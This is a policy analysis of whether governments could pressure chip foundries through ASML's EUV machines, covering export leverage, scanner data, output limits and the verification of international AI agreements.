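Threatening to deliver machines late is more practical while they are scarce. ASML's management expects its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article from the German investor site AktienCheck. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that some customers are already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. If TSMC lost a delivery slot, ASML could probably sell the machine to another foundry, so the delay would do very little harm to ASML or the Dutch government. Scarcity also makes the slot more valuable to TSMC.

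Withholding upgrades costs ASML more, because no other customer can buy an upgrade for TSMC's scanners. But ASML would mostly be postponing the income, since it could install the upgrade once the foundry complied. Both penalties are also easier to reverse than a shortage of parts, which leaves broken machines to repair.

The Dutch government has no general power to change the order in which ASML supplies its customers. It could delay export licences for Taiwan and South Korea, but machines for Intel and Rapidus can leave under the EU's general licence, so the delay would favour some foundries because of where they are. ASML also has contracts with its customers, and EU competition law limits how far a dominant company may discriminate between buyers. A government order would give ASML a defence, but quiet pressure might not.

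Delays also take effect slowly, since a scanner that arrives three months late may not reduce output until the following year. In the example, delaying six scanners could be enough to obtain a report but not to make TSMC give up a $6.5 billion customer.

A government could also offer better treatment to a foundry that complied. If B is the benefit and r is the probability that the government will keep its promise, the foundry gains from accepting when r × B > C. The benefit could be an earlier delivery, or a licence covering several years of parts instead of repeated applications. A longer licence costs the Dutch government almost nothing and lowers the foundry's risk of an interruption, so it might be enough to persuade the foundry to provide a quarterly report.

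Earlier deliveries are harder to offer to many foundries at once. ASML can build a limited number of scanners, so moving one foundry up the queue moves another down. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel all complied, none of them would gain a place, although any that later stopped complying could still lose one. The government must also give something up whenever a promise secures compliance, whereas it bears most of the burden of a threat when a foundry refuses.

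ASML would have to administer these penalties and rewards, but The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s invisible hand in the chip race* reports that ASML and the Belgian chip research centre imec are wary of becoming geopolitical tools.

### Does ASML give Europe leverage?

European analysts disagree about how much the Netherlands and the EU can gain from ASML's monopoly. *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), by Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the EU should stop trying to produce every kind of chip and instead aim for "sovereignty through indispensability", which means controlling inputs that other countries cannot replace.

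Poitiers and Schenk expect this to help Europe in several ways. Other powers sometimes need its consent, as the United States does when it wants to keep lithography tools out of China. Europe can threaten to retaliate if others exploit their own chokepoints. Countries that depend on European inputs also have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

Two years earlier, Sanne van der Lugt (2024) had made a more combative argument in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, published by an institute at Bocconi University. She wrote that the EU's largest members failed to recognize ASML's value. In her view, they treated it as something to trade for better terms for their car industries in a dispute over American subsidies, when they could have used it to obtain the chip technology that Europe lacks. She also claimed, without giving a source, that Washington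 had brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations over ASML.

Van der Lugt argued that the matter became one for the EU in October 2023, when the United States restricted older machines that the Dutch had chosen not to restrict. Until then, she argued, it had concerned export control, which each member state decides for itself, but overruling the Dutch turned it into a trade dispute. She wanted the EU to consider its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it use measures such as tariffs and trade limits to respond to economic pressure from other countries.

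Casteels accepts that American controls depend on Dutch cooperation but denies that this gives Europe much power. The United States could do without Dutch consent much more easily than the Netherlands could replace American customers, components and regulatory cooperation. Casteels also cites ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that Europe provided less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025. The United States has the foreign direct product rule, and the Netherlands has no equivalent.

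Others have made parts of the same case. EUISS, the EU's agency for security studies, quotes its analyst Joris Teer on ASML's "significant production in the US". *The Limits of Leverage*, published in the personal newsletter guywj, goes further and argues that owning ASML has led to the Dutch being pushed around more, since most decisions about the company's exports began with American pressure.

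Casteels is more convincing where Europe and the United States want different things. The Dutch government has repeatedly restricted ASML's sales at Washington's request, and there is no comparable case of the United States changing course because of a Dutch threat to withhold EUV machines. Poitiers and Schenk are more convincing about consent, since refusing to cooperate is much easier than forcing someone else to act. If Washington wanted ASML's support for TSMC to depend on customer screening, the Dutch could bargain over the terms.

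None of these papers argues that Europe could use ASML to impose duties on TSMC. American consent would matter more for that than European unity. If the US government supported the duty, R would be small and American control over the light source would strengthen the Dutch threat. If it opposed the duty, the Dutch would be threatening a company whose largest customers are American, while relying on American parts to keep ASML in business.

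Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, suggests pooling export control decisions at EU level, because any retaliation now falls on The Hague alone. Pooling would spread the retaliation and so reduce R for the Netherlands, but it would also give a say to governments whose car makers and phone companies need TSMC's chips, so the EU might find it harder to agree on a threat. Bruegel acknowledges other obstacles, such as national control of intelligence, and proposes a compromise in which member states keep the decision but share information and receive opinions from the European Commission.

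### Which governments would need EUV pressure

Governments can already regulate the foundries that operate EUV machines in their territory. A government that can inspect a factory, fine its owner or prosecute its managers has less reason to work through a Dutch supplier.

| Government | Power over foundries without ASML | What pressure through ASML adds |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Can regulate TSMC and every factory in Taiwan | Almost nothing |
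| South Korea | Can regulate Samsung, SK Hynix and every factory in South Korea | Almost nothing |
| United States | Can regulate factories in the United States and restrict many chips made abroad | A second penalty |
| Netherlands | Has no direct authority over any of the foundries that use EUV | Its main means of influence |
| A coalition | Each member can regulate the factories on its soil | A penalty for foundries in countries outside the coalition |

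Taiwan could require TSMC to report its AI chip output as soon as the legislature agreed. The threat of a fine of a few million dollars for each missing report would be far more believable than the threat of losing ASML's support, because Taiwan would lose nothing by collecting the fine. Taiwan also uses export controls on particular buyers, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted companies.

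The United States can directly regulate Intel's factories and TSMC's in Arizona, and its chip rules already reach TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Pressure through ASML could help if a court struck down those rules or if foundries managed without American tools, neither of which seems likely soon.

The Netherlands most needs indirect pressure and is least able to withstand the consequences of applying it. It would not need ASML to put pressure on Intel's factory in Ireland, since the EU could pass a law that applies there.

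A coalition of governments would be in the strongest position to threaten to withhold support, but it might rarely need to. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and the EU all agreed on output reporting, each could require it by law, and together they would cover nearly every factory that uses EUV. Withholding ASML's support would be a backup penalty for a foundry that ignored its own government, which few would do.

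ASML would be more useful to the coalition if one of those governments stayed out. A foundry might then avoid the duty by moving AI orders to factories there, and the members could respond by delaying the foundry's new scanners. But that would put them in a dispute with the home government as well as the foundry. If Taiwan stayed out, the coalition would lack the factories that make most AI processors, and a threat to stop those factories would be about as hard to believe as a Dutch threat made alone.

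### When the home government forbids compliance

A home government can turn a cheap duty into an expensive one by punishing the foundry for accepting it. If H is the punishment the foundry expects at home, it complies only when:

p × L > C + H

A quarterly report might cost $5 million to prepare, but H could include fines, prison sentences for managers or the loss of operating permits. TSMC cannot avoid such penalties by moving, because most of its EUV factories are in Taiwan. Taiwan and South Korea also have laws restricting the transfer abroad of technology they consider vital. A count of finished chips would probably not fall under those laws, but process data or a customer's chip layout might.

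An American request in 2021 gives some idea of how a foundry would respond. During the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information about their stocks, orders and customers. The request was formally voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other tools if companies did not answer. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments were concerned about trade secrets. TSMC replied by the November deadline but said it had disclosed no data about specific customers.

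A foundry facing conflicting demands from two governments would probably look for a similar compromise. It could ask its home government for permission, report totals without names, or send the data to its home regulator, which would pass on a summary. It could also accept the duty at its factories abroad and refuse it at home. A foundry that did not want to choose between the governments could leave the rest to their officials.

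Without a compromise, the foundry would most likely obey its home government. That government can act against the foundry's managers and factories the same day, while a loss of parts would take weeks or months to reduce output. The foundry would also expect the government to negotiate for it, and might ask for compensation.

China could create the same conflict for companies with factories there, including TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes two relevant decrees, one on supply chains published on 7 April 2026 and one on foreign jurisdiction published on 13 April. Both took effect immediately, and they mostly consolidate and extend powers that China had built up since 2020.

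The supply chain decree allows Chinese authorities to investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones and to restrict their trade, investment and visas. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that a company could face these measures for ending a contract in order to comply with foreign sanctions. Trivium China's *Caught in the Crossfire* says the wording is broad enough to cover companies that withhold key components because of their home country's export controls. Both ASML and the foundries could therefore be targets.

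Under the second decree, China's justice ministry can identify a foreign measure as improper and order people not to carry it out. Trivium China says everyone in China would then have to disobey the measure. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) lists fines, asset freezes and a ban on transferring data among the penalties for violating such an order. It also says the decrees leave key terms undefined and lack detailed rules for applying them, which gives officials wide discretion.

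Trivium China expected Beijing to punish foreign officials first and thought companies were probably safe for the time being, because punishing them would discourage investment. But Fangda Partners (2026), a Chinese law firm, reports that the commerce ministry soon used rules that predate both decrees to issue its first formal blocking order against American measures, on 2 May.

China would have some reason to object to a duty to report output worldwide, particularly if the reports included data from TSMC's factory in Nanjing. It would have a much stronger reason to object to a duty to refuse Chinese customers. TSMC might then have to break one country's rules to obey the other's, unless it sold or closed its Chinese factories.

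### What ASML could lose in China

The debate over the MATCH Act has produced several estimates of what ASML would lose if it could no longer serve the Chinese market. One widely repeated estimate is that revenue would fall by 14 to 15 per cent and operating profit by 16 to 17 per cent. In November 2026, IO+ attributed this estimate to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, and described it as the effect of a ban on servicing.

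The figure almost certainly comes from Bank of America. *美國《MATCH法案》擴大全球晶片管制！對ASML有何影響？*, a Taiwanese news article by 莊 published in April, seven months earlier, attributed the same percentages to the bank's scenario for a full ban on DUV exports and related services. AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, an automated summary of an Investing.com report, also credits the bank and specifies that the ban covers immersion tools. No known public statement by Dassen gives the figure.

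The size of ASML's Chinese service business also makes IO+'s version implausible. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion as the usually cited figure for the service revenue at risk. That is only 2 to 3 per cent of ASML's expected 2026 sales. To lose 14 to 15 per cent, ASML would also have to stop selling machines in China.

| Estimate | What it covers |
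|---|---|
| 14 to 15 per cent of revenue, Bank of America | A full ban on immersion DUV sales and services in China, before any gains elsewhere |
| About 10 per cent of 2028 revenue, JPMorgan | The shortfall against earlier forecasts if the MATCH Act takes effect |
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion, cited by IO+ | Service revenue in China |
| Up to $9 billion, cited by IO+ | All sales in China |

The JPMorgan estimate comes from *1/3 unter dem Rekord* (2026), a German article for investors. It is hard to compare with Bank of America's because the two banks chose different years and may have assumed different levels of demand elsewhere. Bank of America expected customers outside China to offset part of the loss. That is plausible for new machines, since ASML's capacity is already short for 2027 and 2028. Service income is harder to replace because customers elsewhere would not pay to service scanners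 in China.

These figures concern older machines in China, but they help gauge what the Dutch government would tolerate elsewhere. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, travelled to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against the bill. He said the stakes for the Netherlands "may be very high", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The Dutch objection was only partly about money, but a government that lobbies this hard to protect about a fifth of ASML's sales would be very reluctant to cut off the company's largest customer.

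### Retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

The Netherlands has backed down once before from a confrontation over a chip company. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. According to Bruegel, Nexperia began moving production know-how to China in summer 2025 and placing unusually large orders with WingSkySemi, a struggling Chinese chipmaker. The Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets, and a Dutch court removed its Chinese-appointed chief executive.

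Beijing responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished chips to the EU. The company made wafers in Hamburg but sent them to Dongguan, China, for cutting and packaging, so Beijing could stop the supply without any power over the German factory. European carmakers feared running out of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

In the second inequality, R turned out to be larger than the Dutch could bear. Nexperia's chips were cheap and technically unremarkable, but a car cannot leave the factory if even one of them is missing. Most of the pressure fell on carmakers in other countries, particularly Germany, which had no part in the original decision. Schenk stresses the packaging step and concludes that factories in Europe do not by themselves protect European buyers.

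The case differs from a threat to withhold support from TSMC, because the Dutch intervened in a company's management and did not cut off a customer. Taiwan and South Korea would also be less likely than China to retaliate with an export ban. They might not need one, since a foundry without enough working scanners would have fewer chips to send to Europe.

Beijing is the more likely source of retaliation if a duty placed on foundries targets Chinese buyers. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to limit exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe if the MATCH Act becomes law. It could do the same if the Netherlands made refusing Chinese customers a condition of ASML's support for foundries. TSMC would also have seen how quickly the Dutch gave way over Nexperia, and might reasonably expect them to give way again before it ran out of spare parts.

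## What EUV machines reveal about chip production

A government that made ASML's support conditional would need to know when a foundry broke the condition. Dutch and American officials cannot enter a TSMC factory in Taiwan to count chips. But ASML's engineers work inside such factories, and its scanners send data back to the company. A government that collected this information through ASML would be using what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

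ASML can tell with some confidence where its EUV scanners are and roughly how much they run, but it is much less able to tell which chips they are making, because a scanner does the same work on a phone processor as on an AI processor.

### What a scanner records and who holds the data

Before a scanner prints a layer, the factory's computer system sends it a job that specifies the reticle, the number of wafers, the dose of light and the position of each exposure field, the rectangle printed in one exposure. The scanner checks the reticle's identifier, finds the alignment marks on the wafer and maps the height of the wafer's surface. It then exposes the fields one by one while sensors measure the light. The scanner can't run without this information, so its logs probably contain most of it. ASML's agreement with the customer determines how much of it leaves the factory.

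ASML says it knows where its EUV scanners are and monitors them online. Its engineers have also presented figures at conferences, such as the average life of a droplet generator in customers' factories and the reflectivity a collector loses per billion pulses. ASML could hardly calculate these without data on running time and laser pulses from its customers' machines. Most of the other entries in the table are inferences from how a scanner works and who needs the data.

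| Data | Who probably holds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the scanner | ASML and the foundry | ASML's statements |
| Interruptions and lost connections | ASML and the foundry | ASML's statements |
| Running time, laser pulses, wear of parts | ASML and the foundry | Inferred from ASML's published averages |
| Number of wafers exposed | The foundry, and probably ASML for machines it services | Inferred |
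| Dose and layout of exposure fields | The foundry, and ASML when it helps to solve a fault | Inferred |
| Alignment measurements | The foundry; ASML's correction software uses them, perhaps without sending them to ASML | Inferred |
| Reticle identifier | The foundry | Inferred |
| Chip design, customer, working dies per wafer | The foundry | Inferred, since a scanner can print without them |

Foundries have good commercial reasons to keep the data in the lower half of this table private, since ASML also supplies their competitors. The dose and the number of EUV layers reveal details of a manufacturing process, and wafer counts show how full a factory is. In 2021 TSMC would not give customer-specific data even to the US government. If a government ordered ASML to pass on wafer counts, foundries would probably try to stop ASML from receiving them.

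A foundry that cut the data connection would still have to order parts. At the lifetimes ASML reported in 2019, a busy scanner needed a new droplet generator every month or two. ASML could therefore use orders and returned parts to estimate how much a disconnected scanner was running. The estimate would be crude, because a foundry that orders more generators may be running its machines harder or stockpiling parts.

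A licence for ASML's parts could also require the foundry to keep its scanners connected. Officials could check this through ASML without seeing wafer counts, and a foundry would find it hard to hide a violation. But officials would learn only that the scanners were connected, not how many AI chips they had helped make.

### The alleged EUV machine in China

In 2026 the US government questioned whether ASML knew where all its machines were. Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation into the dispute, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML's senior leaders whether an EUV scanner could have reached China, where ASML has never had permission to sell one. ASML responded to an April meeting with Lutnick by sending Washington officials a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in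 China".

According to the document, 314 EUV machines were in use worldwide and 26 had been decommissioned, none of them in China. Before its release, outsiders had to estimate the size of the fleet. The document also said that ASML automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers cannot move a machine without ASML because the machines need special handling. A Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews says the scanners communicate with ASML continuously.

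ASML's public denial covered parts as well as complete machines. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, a Reuters report of 19 June by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, quotes the company as denying that it had ever sent China any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

American officials have published no evidence for the claim. Several told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML had sent Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for use with EUV systems. They would not provide records, saying the information was sensitive, and did not say they had proof of an EUV machine operating in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told the magazine on 2 July that his government was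 not investigating the allegation.

ASML is much more convincing than Lutnick about complete machines. An EUV scanner weighs 180 tonnes, has about 100,000 components and travels on several aircraft, according to Tom's Hardware. A thief would have to take it apart, fly it to China, reassemble it and keep it supplied with droplet generators and collectors. The factory that lost it would have to explain its absence to ASML's engineers. Many industry experts told The Economist that the shipment of an entire machine was highly unlikely.

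However, some of ASML's arguments are weaker than they sound. A lost connection shows that something has happened to a scanner, but not where it has gone, so ASML would still have to send someone to look. For the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably no longer send data, ASML must be relying on records or visits. Those machines would also be an obvious source of second-hand parts.

The claim about relocation depends on customers lacking ASML's handling equipment and expertise. If ASML had sent EUV transport equipment to China, as the officials allege and the company denies, relocation would be easier for a Chinese buyer. China already has some of the expertise, since former ASML engineers have built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen.

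Components are much harder to track than machines. The Economist reports that some experts believe EUV-related parts could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML might not know about parts it never handled. The company says its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' factories, but customers such as TSMC do some of the maintenance themselves, so ASML's staff may not see every part that comes out of a machine.

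ASML's denial leaves another gap because it uses the phrase "specially designed", which the EU's export control list also uses for lithography components. A part that fits both EUV and DUV scanners might not meet that description, in which case ASML could lawfully send it to China for a DUV machine. The officials and ASML could therefore disagree about the same shipment without either lying, although no public evidence shows that this happened.

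The dispute shows a problem with any scheme that relies on ASML's data. Senior officials in Washington did not believe the inventory, even though it came from the only company that makes the machines. A government that wanted to penalise TSMC based on ASML's records would face the same objection from Taiwan, and would need a way for others to check the records.

### From machines to a limit on chips

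Knowing how many scanners a foundry has makes it possible to calculate the most chips it could produce with them:

Maximum chips per machine per year = (wafers per hour × operating hours per year ÷ EUV passes per wafer) × good dies per wafer

One machine does not print whole chips by itself. The result is its share of what the foundry's EUV fleet can make.

Most of the inputs come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel's figure for a 3-nanometre wafer is 20 EUV passes, which agrees with SemiWiki's. He assumes that scanners are available about 90 per cent of the time, or 7,884 hours a year, and expose roughly 75 wafers an hour, although ASML rates its current standard model at 220 an hour.

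Dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer, accounts for part of the difference between 75 and 220. EUV light delivers its energy in relatively few photons, which arrive at random, so a low dose leaves some features with too little light and causes defects. The random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of photons, so doubling the dose cuts it by about 30 per cent but doubles the time the scanner spends exposing each field.

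The scanner also needs time to change wafers and move between fields, and a higher dose does not lengthen that part:

Seconds per wafer = handling time + exposure time at the reference dose × (dose ÷ reference dose)

At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 16.4 seconds. If ASML's rating applies at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and the scanner at that dose spends half its time exposing wafers and half handling them, a wafer would take 24.5 seconds at 60 millijoules and 32.7 seconds at 90.

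The last input is the number of dies on a wafer. A standard approximation, with wafer diameter d and die area A, is:

Dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, the size of a large AI processor, or about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, a typical size for a phone processor. The table assumes that every die works, because the limit should not depend on yield, which the foundry keeps secret. Its last column uses Patel's estimate that the chips for one gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity require 2 million EUV passes.

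| Case | Wafers per hour | EUV passes per machine per year | Large AI dies, at most | Phone dies, at most | Machines per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 millijoules | 220 | 1.73 million | 5.6 million | 56 million | 1.2 |
| 60 millijoules | 147 | 1.16 million | 3.7 million | 37 million | 1.7 |
| 90 millijoules | 110 | 0.87 million | 2.8 million | 28 million | 2.3 |
| Patel's speed | 75 | 0.59 million | 1.9 million | 19 million | 3.4 |

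Patel rounds the last figure to three and a half machines per gigawatt. His result is consistent with his inputs, but this confirms only his arithmetic, because the 2 million passes are also his estimate. At ASML's rated speed, the same work would take about a third as many machines.

Dose alone probably does not explain such a low speed. In this example, a scanner would slow to 75 wafers an hour only at a dose of almost 150 millijoules. Patel's figure may also allow for older, slower machines and for time spent waiting for wafers or running tests. He said that, for simplicity, he was ignoring improvements in throughput.

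If an inspector assumed Patel's 75 wafers an hour but the foundry actually ran at 147, the foundry could hide almost half of its output. Assuming 220 would avoid this mistake, but a foundry could then exceed a volume cap by a wide margin and still stay below the inspector's limit.

At three and a half machines per gigawatt, ASML's 314 active EUV machines could support about 90 gigawatts of new AI computing a year if they made nothing else. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Even with a good deal more added elsewhere, actual production would be well below the 90-gigawatt limit.

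Yield adds further uncertainty. A simple model gives the share of working dies as e^(−A × D), where A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of the large dies and about 90 per cent of the small ones would work, leaving 29 of the 64 large dies on a wafer. Designers can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged parts, so the number of large dies a foundry could sell from each wafer would lie between 29 and 64.

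Patel's estimate also implies that roughly two-fifths of the EUV passes behind an AI data centre would take place outside the foundry, at the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A regulator that collected scanner data only from foundries would miss them. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3-nanometre wafers account for 1.1 million passes. If a 5-nanometre wafer takes about ten passes, some 840,000 of the estimated total are left for memory, or about five per wafer.

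### Why phone chips and AI chips look the same

According to the table, a foundry can use the same machine to make either 5.6 million AI dies or 56 million phone dies. Both take 86,700 wafers and 1.73 million passes. A regulator who sees only the number of passes cannot tell whether the foundry made AI dies, phone dies or a mix, and in what proportion.

The layout of the exposure fields would not be enough to tell AI chips from phone chips. One AI die of 800 square millimetres nearly fills the largest field a scanner can print. So do eight phone dies of 100 square millimetres, which a foundry would normally print together to save time. The log could therefore have the same field size and the same number of fields per wafer in both cases.

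Scanner data would be more useful for checking a report that the foundry had already filed. For each product, the regulator would multiply the declared number of wafers by the number of EUV layers, then add up the results:

Total passes = (wafers of product 1 × its EUV layers) + (wafers of product 2 × its EUV layers) + … + tests and repeats

If the scanners had logged many more passes than the declared products required, the foundry would have to explain the extra passes. This comparison would catch a foundry that left whole batches of wafers out of its report, but not one that described them falsely.

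Suppose a foundry with 100 scanners logs 60 million passes in a year. It declares 1 million wafers of AI processors and 2 million wafers of phone processors, each with 20 EUV layers, which matches the logged total. But 1.5 million wafers of each would also take 60 million passes, so the foundry could have made half a million more wafers of AI processors than it declared.

Even the total would never match exactly, because foundries expose test wafers and sometimes strip and reprint a layer that went wrong. If the regulator allowed a 1 per cent discrepancy, 600,000 passes could go unexplained, enough for 30,000 wafers at 3 nanometres. By Patel's figures, this is more than half the 3-nanometre wafers in a gigawatt of AI computing.

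The reticle identifier could distinguish the two kinds of chip, since each reticle carries the pattern of a particular design. But in the scanner's log it is only a label, so someone would have to match it with the foundry's or the reticle shop's records, which a dishonest foundry would want to keep from a regulator.

A regulator with a record of every EUV pass in the world would also miss the advanced chips that Chinese factories make with DUV machines alone.

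### Inspectors, treaties and registers

Researchers working on ways to verify international AI agreements have proposed several uses for EUV machines. They generally assume an agreement between governments that gives inspectors the right to enter factories. Inspections would provide much better information than ASML could alone, but they require the kind of cooperation that a threat against a foundry is supposed to replace.

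*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors visiting a chip factory could use its floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate the maximum number of chips it could make. Finding an EUV scanner would also show what kind of chips the factory could make. The paper classes the method as "access-dependent" because the country under inspection has to let the inspectors in.

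According to Wasil and colleagues, the main way to cheat is to conceal manufacturing capacity. ASML's delivery records could help inspectors detect this. If the company had delivered 100 scanners to a foundry and inspectors found 90, they would know to ask about the other ten. ASML would have to share its delivery list, which should be much easier to obtain than wafer data because the Dutch government already knows which machines it has licensed for export. The count would still give only the loose limit calculated above, unless inspectors could also see production records.

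*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, with a draft treaty that would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would have a technical body to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival.

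Article VI of the draft would place chip factories, including those that make high-bandwidth memory and logic chips, and "key inputs" under monitoring, which would continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The article does not mention EUV machines, but the accompanying notes name them as an input to monitor from the start, along with memory, logic dies and packaging. Any factory that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The body would oversee the closure or conversion of monitored factories, and this oversight could cover old scanners like the 26 that ASML lists as decommissioned.

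Scher and colleagues expect little difficulty telling phone chips from AI chips, because today's AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This is true of finished chips, but manufacturers add the memory only during packaging, after the last EUV pass. The treaty would solve this problem by sending monitors to every later stage of production, where they could tell the chips apart without EUV data.

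The draft treaty's rules are harder to apply to the machines themselves. Member countries would need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to sell each other equipment for making AI chips. Equipment for making other advanced chips could move freely between members. EUV scanners are used to make both kinds of chip. If the treaty's annexes classed them as AI equipment, China could block ASML's deliveries to TSMC or Intel, which would give Beijing more power over the supply of EUV machines than it has ever had. If the annexes classed them as ordinary equipment, the treaty's strictest control on transfers would not cover the most important machine in the supply chain.

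ASML and TSMC would have little discretion under the treaty, because each government would have to make its own companies comply. Taiwan could not easily sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to the problem of stray components. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large AI training runs. One part is an international register of critical chipmaking equipment, which would cover EUV and High-NA scanners, their optics and lasers, reticles, pellicles and advanced packaging machines. Suppliers would have to declare what they hold and record every transfer, using barcodes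 or radio tags, and inspectors would visit both suppliers and factories.

Such a register could have helped to resolve the dispute over China. If each optical module and transport frame had a recorded owner and location, American officials could have named the item they thought was missing, and ASML could have shown it to them. The register would take a lot of work to maintain, because droplet generators and collectors constantly move between foundries and ASML's repair centres. It would also depend on hundreds of suppliers reporting honestly. But ASML must already keep track of many of these parts to repair and reuse them.

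Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have factories report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to a second register. Inspectors would compare the reports with the factory's output logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies. This is a better test than counting EUV passes, because a foundry that reported AI processors as phone chips would need its customers' records to match. But it requires the foundry and its customers to cooperate, and ASML could not supply any missing records.

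One of the penalties in the paper is close to conditional support. A company that made undeclared transfers, or whose inventory did not match its declarations, could lose future access to regulated components. For a foundry, these would include parts for its EUV scanners. An international body would decide on the penalty, so the Dutch government would not have to justify it alone.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, including the three above. Koopmanschap also worked on the Pause Button paper. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production and three would inspect chip factories, but only two would put export controls on chipmaking equipment.

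For now that may be the right priority. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly. That would change if dangerous AI systems came to need far fewer chips, since a smaller or less advanced factory might then be enough. They conclude that in that case, tracking equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls on factories.

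EUV machines are easier to track than AI chips already in use. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them, and it had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. ASML claims to know the location of all 340 of its EUV machines. Even if that claim needs checking, 340 machines the size of a bus are far easier to check than millions of chips small enough to carry in a suitcase.

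Koopmanschap and Barten consider production monitoring technically sufficient today, partly because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines. They leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, such as whether ASML may share its customers' data, whether foundries would open their production logs, and whether Taiwan would allow either.

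## Which duties on finished chips the pressure can and cannot enforce

A foundry needs ASML's support to print wafers, but many duties proposed for AI chips depend on work that other companies do before or after printing. If a foundry cannot perform a duty itself, a threat to its scanners can at most make it pressure a company that can.

### Where security features, identities and firmware enter a chip

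The designer decides which circuits a chip contains and gives the foundry a layout, the files that describe the shapes on every layer. The foundry checks the layout against its manufacturing rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires. It does not need to know what the circuits do, and would find it hard to work out.

A foundry could find it hard to check whether a chip contains a required off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, describes a proposed off-switch made of 10,000 small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. A foundry ordered to refuse chips without these blocks would have to find them among the rest of the circuitry or trust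 the designer to point them out.

A reticle prints the same pattern on every die, so a tester has to give each chip its identity later, usually by burning out some of the tiny fuses on the finished die. The fuses can also store a secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, and the vendor signs a certificate for that key. Some foundries do this testing themselves, but designers also use specialists such as ASE and KYEC in Taiwan.

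According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its BlueField-3 network processor receives a certificate during production, in memory that nobody can overwrite. For a switch tray, a finished piece of data-centre equipment, Nvidia has a separate signing authority at each manufacturing facility, under a root certificate it controls (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia can therefore issue identities wherever it has its products assembled, without involving the foundry.

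The vendor also supplies the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. The chip checks the firmware for the vendor's signature before running it. The vendor can replace the firmware after the sale, so it can change what the chip allows years after the foundry printed it.

### Eight duties compared

The table lists the seven duties that a government might place on a foundry, plus limits on how chips are used after sale. The last column shows whether withholding EUV support would punish the company responsible and be proportionate to the breach. Cutting off parts would hurt all of a foundry's customers, so it suits only large, deliberate breaches. Delaying machines or upgrades is a milder penalty.

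| Duty | Who performs it, and when | Can the foundry do it alone? | Would a breach be visible? | Is withholding EUV support proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
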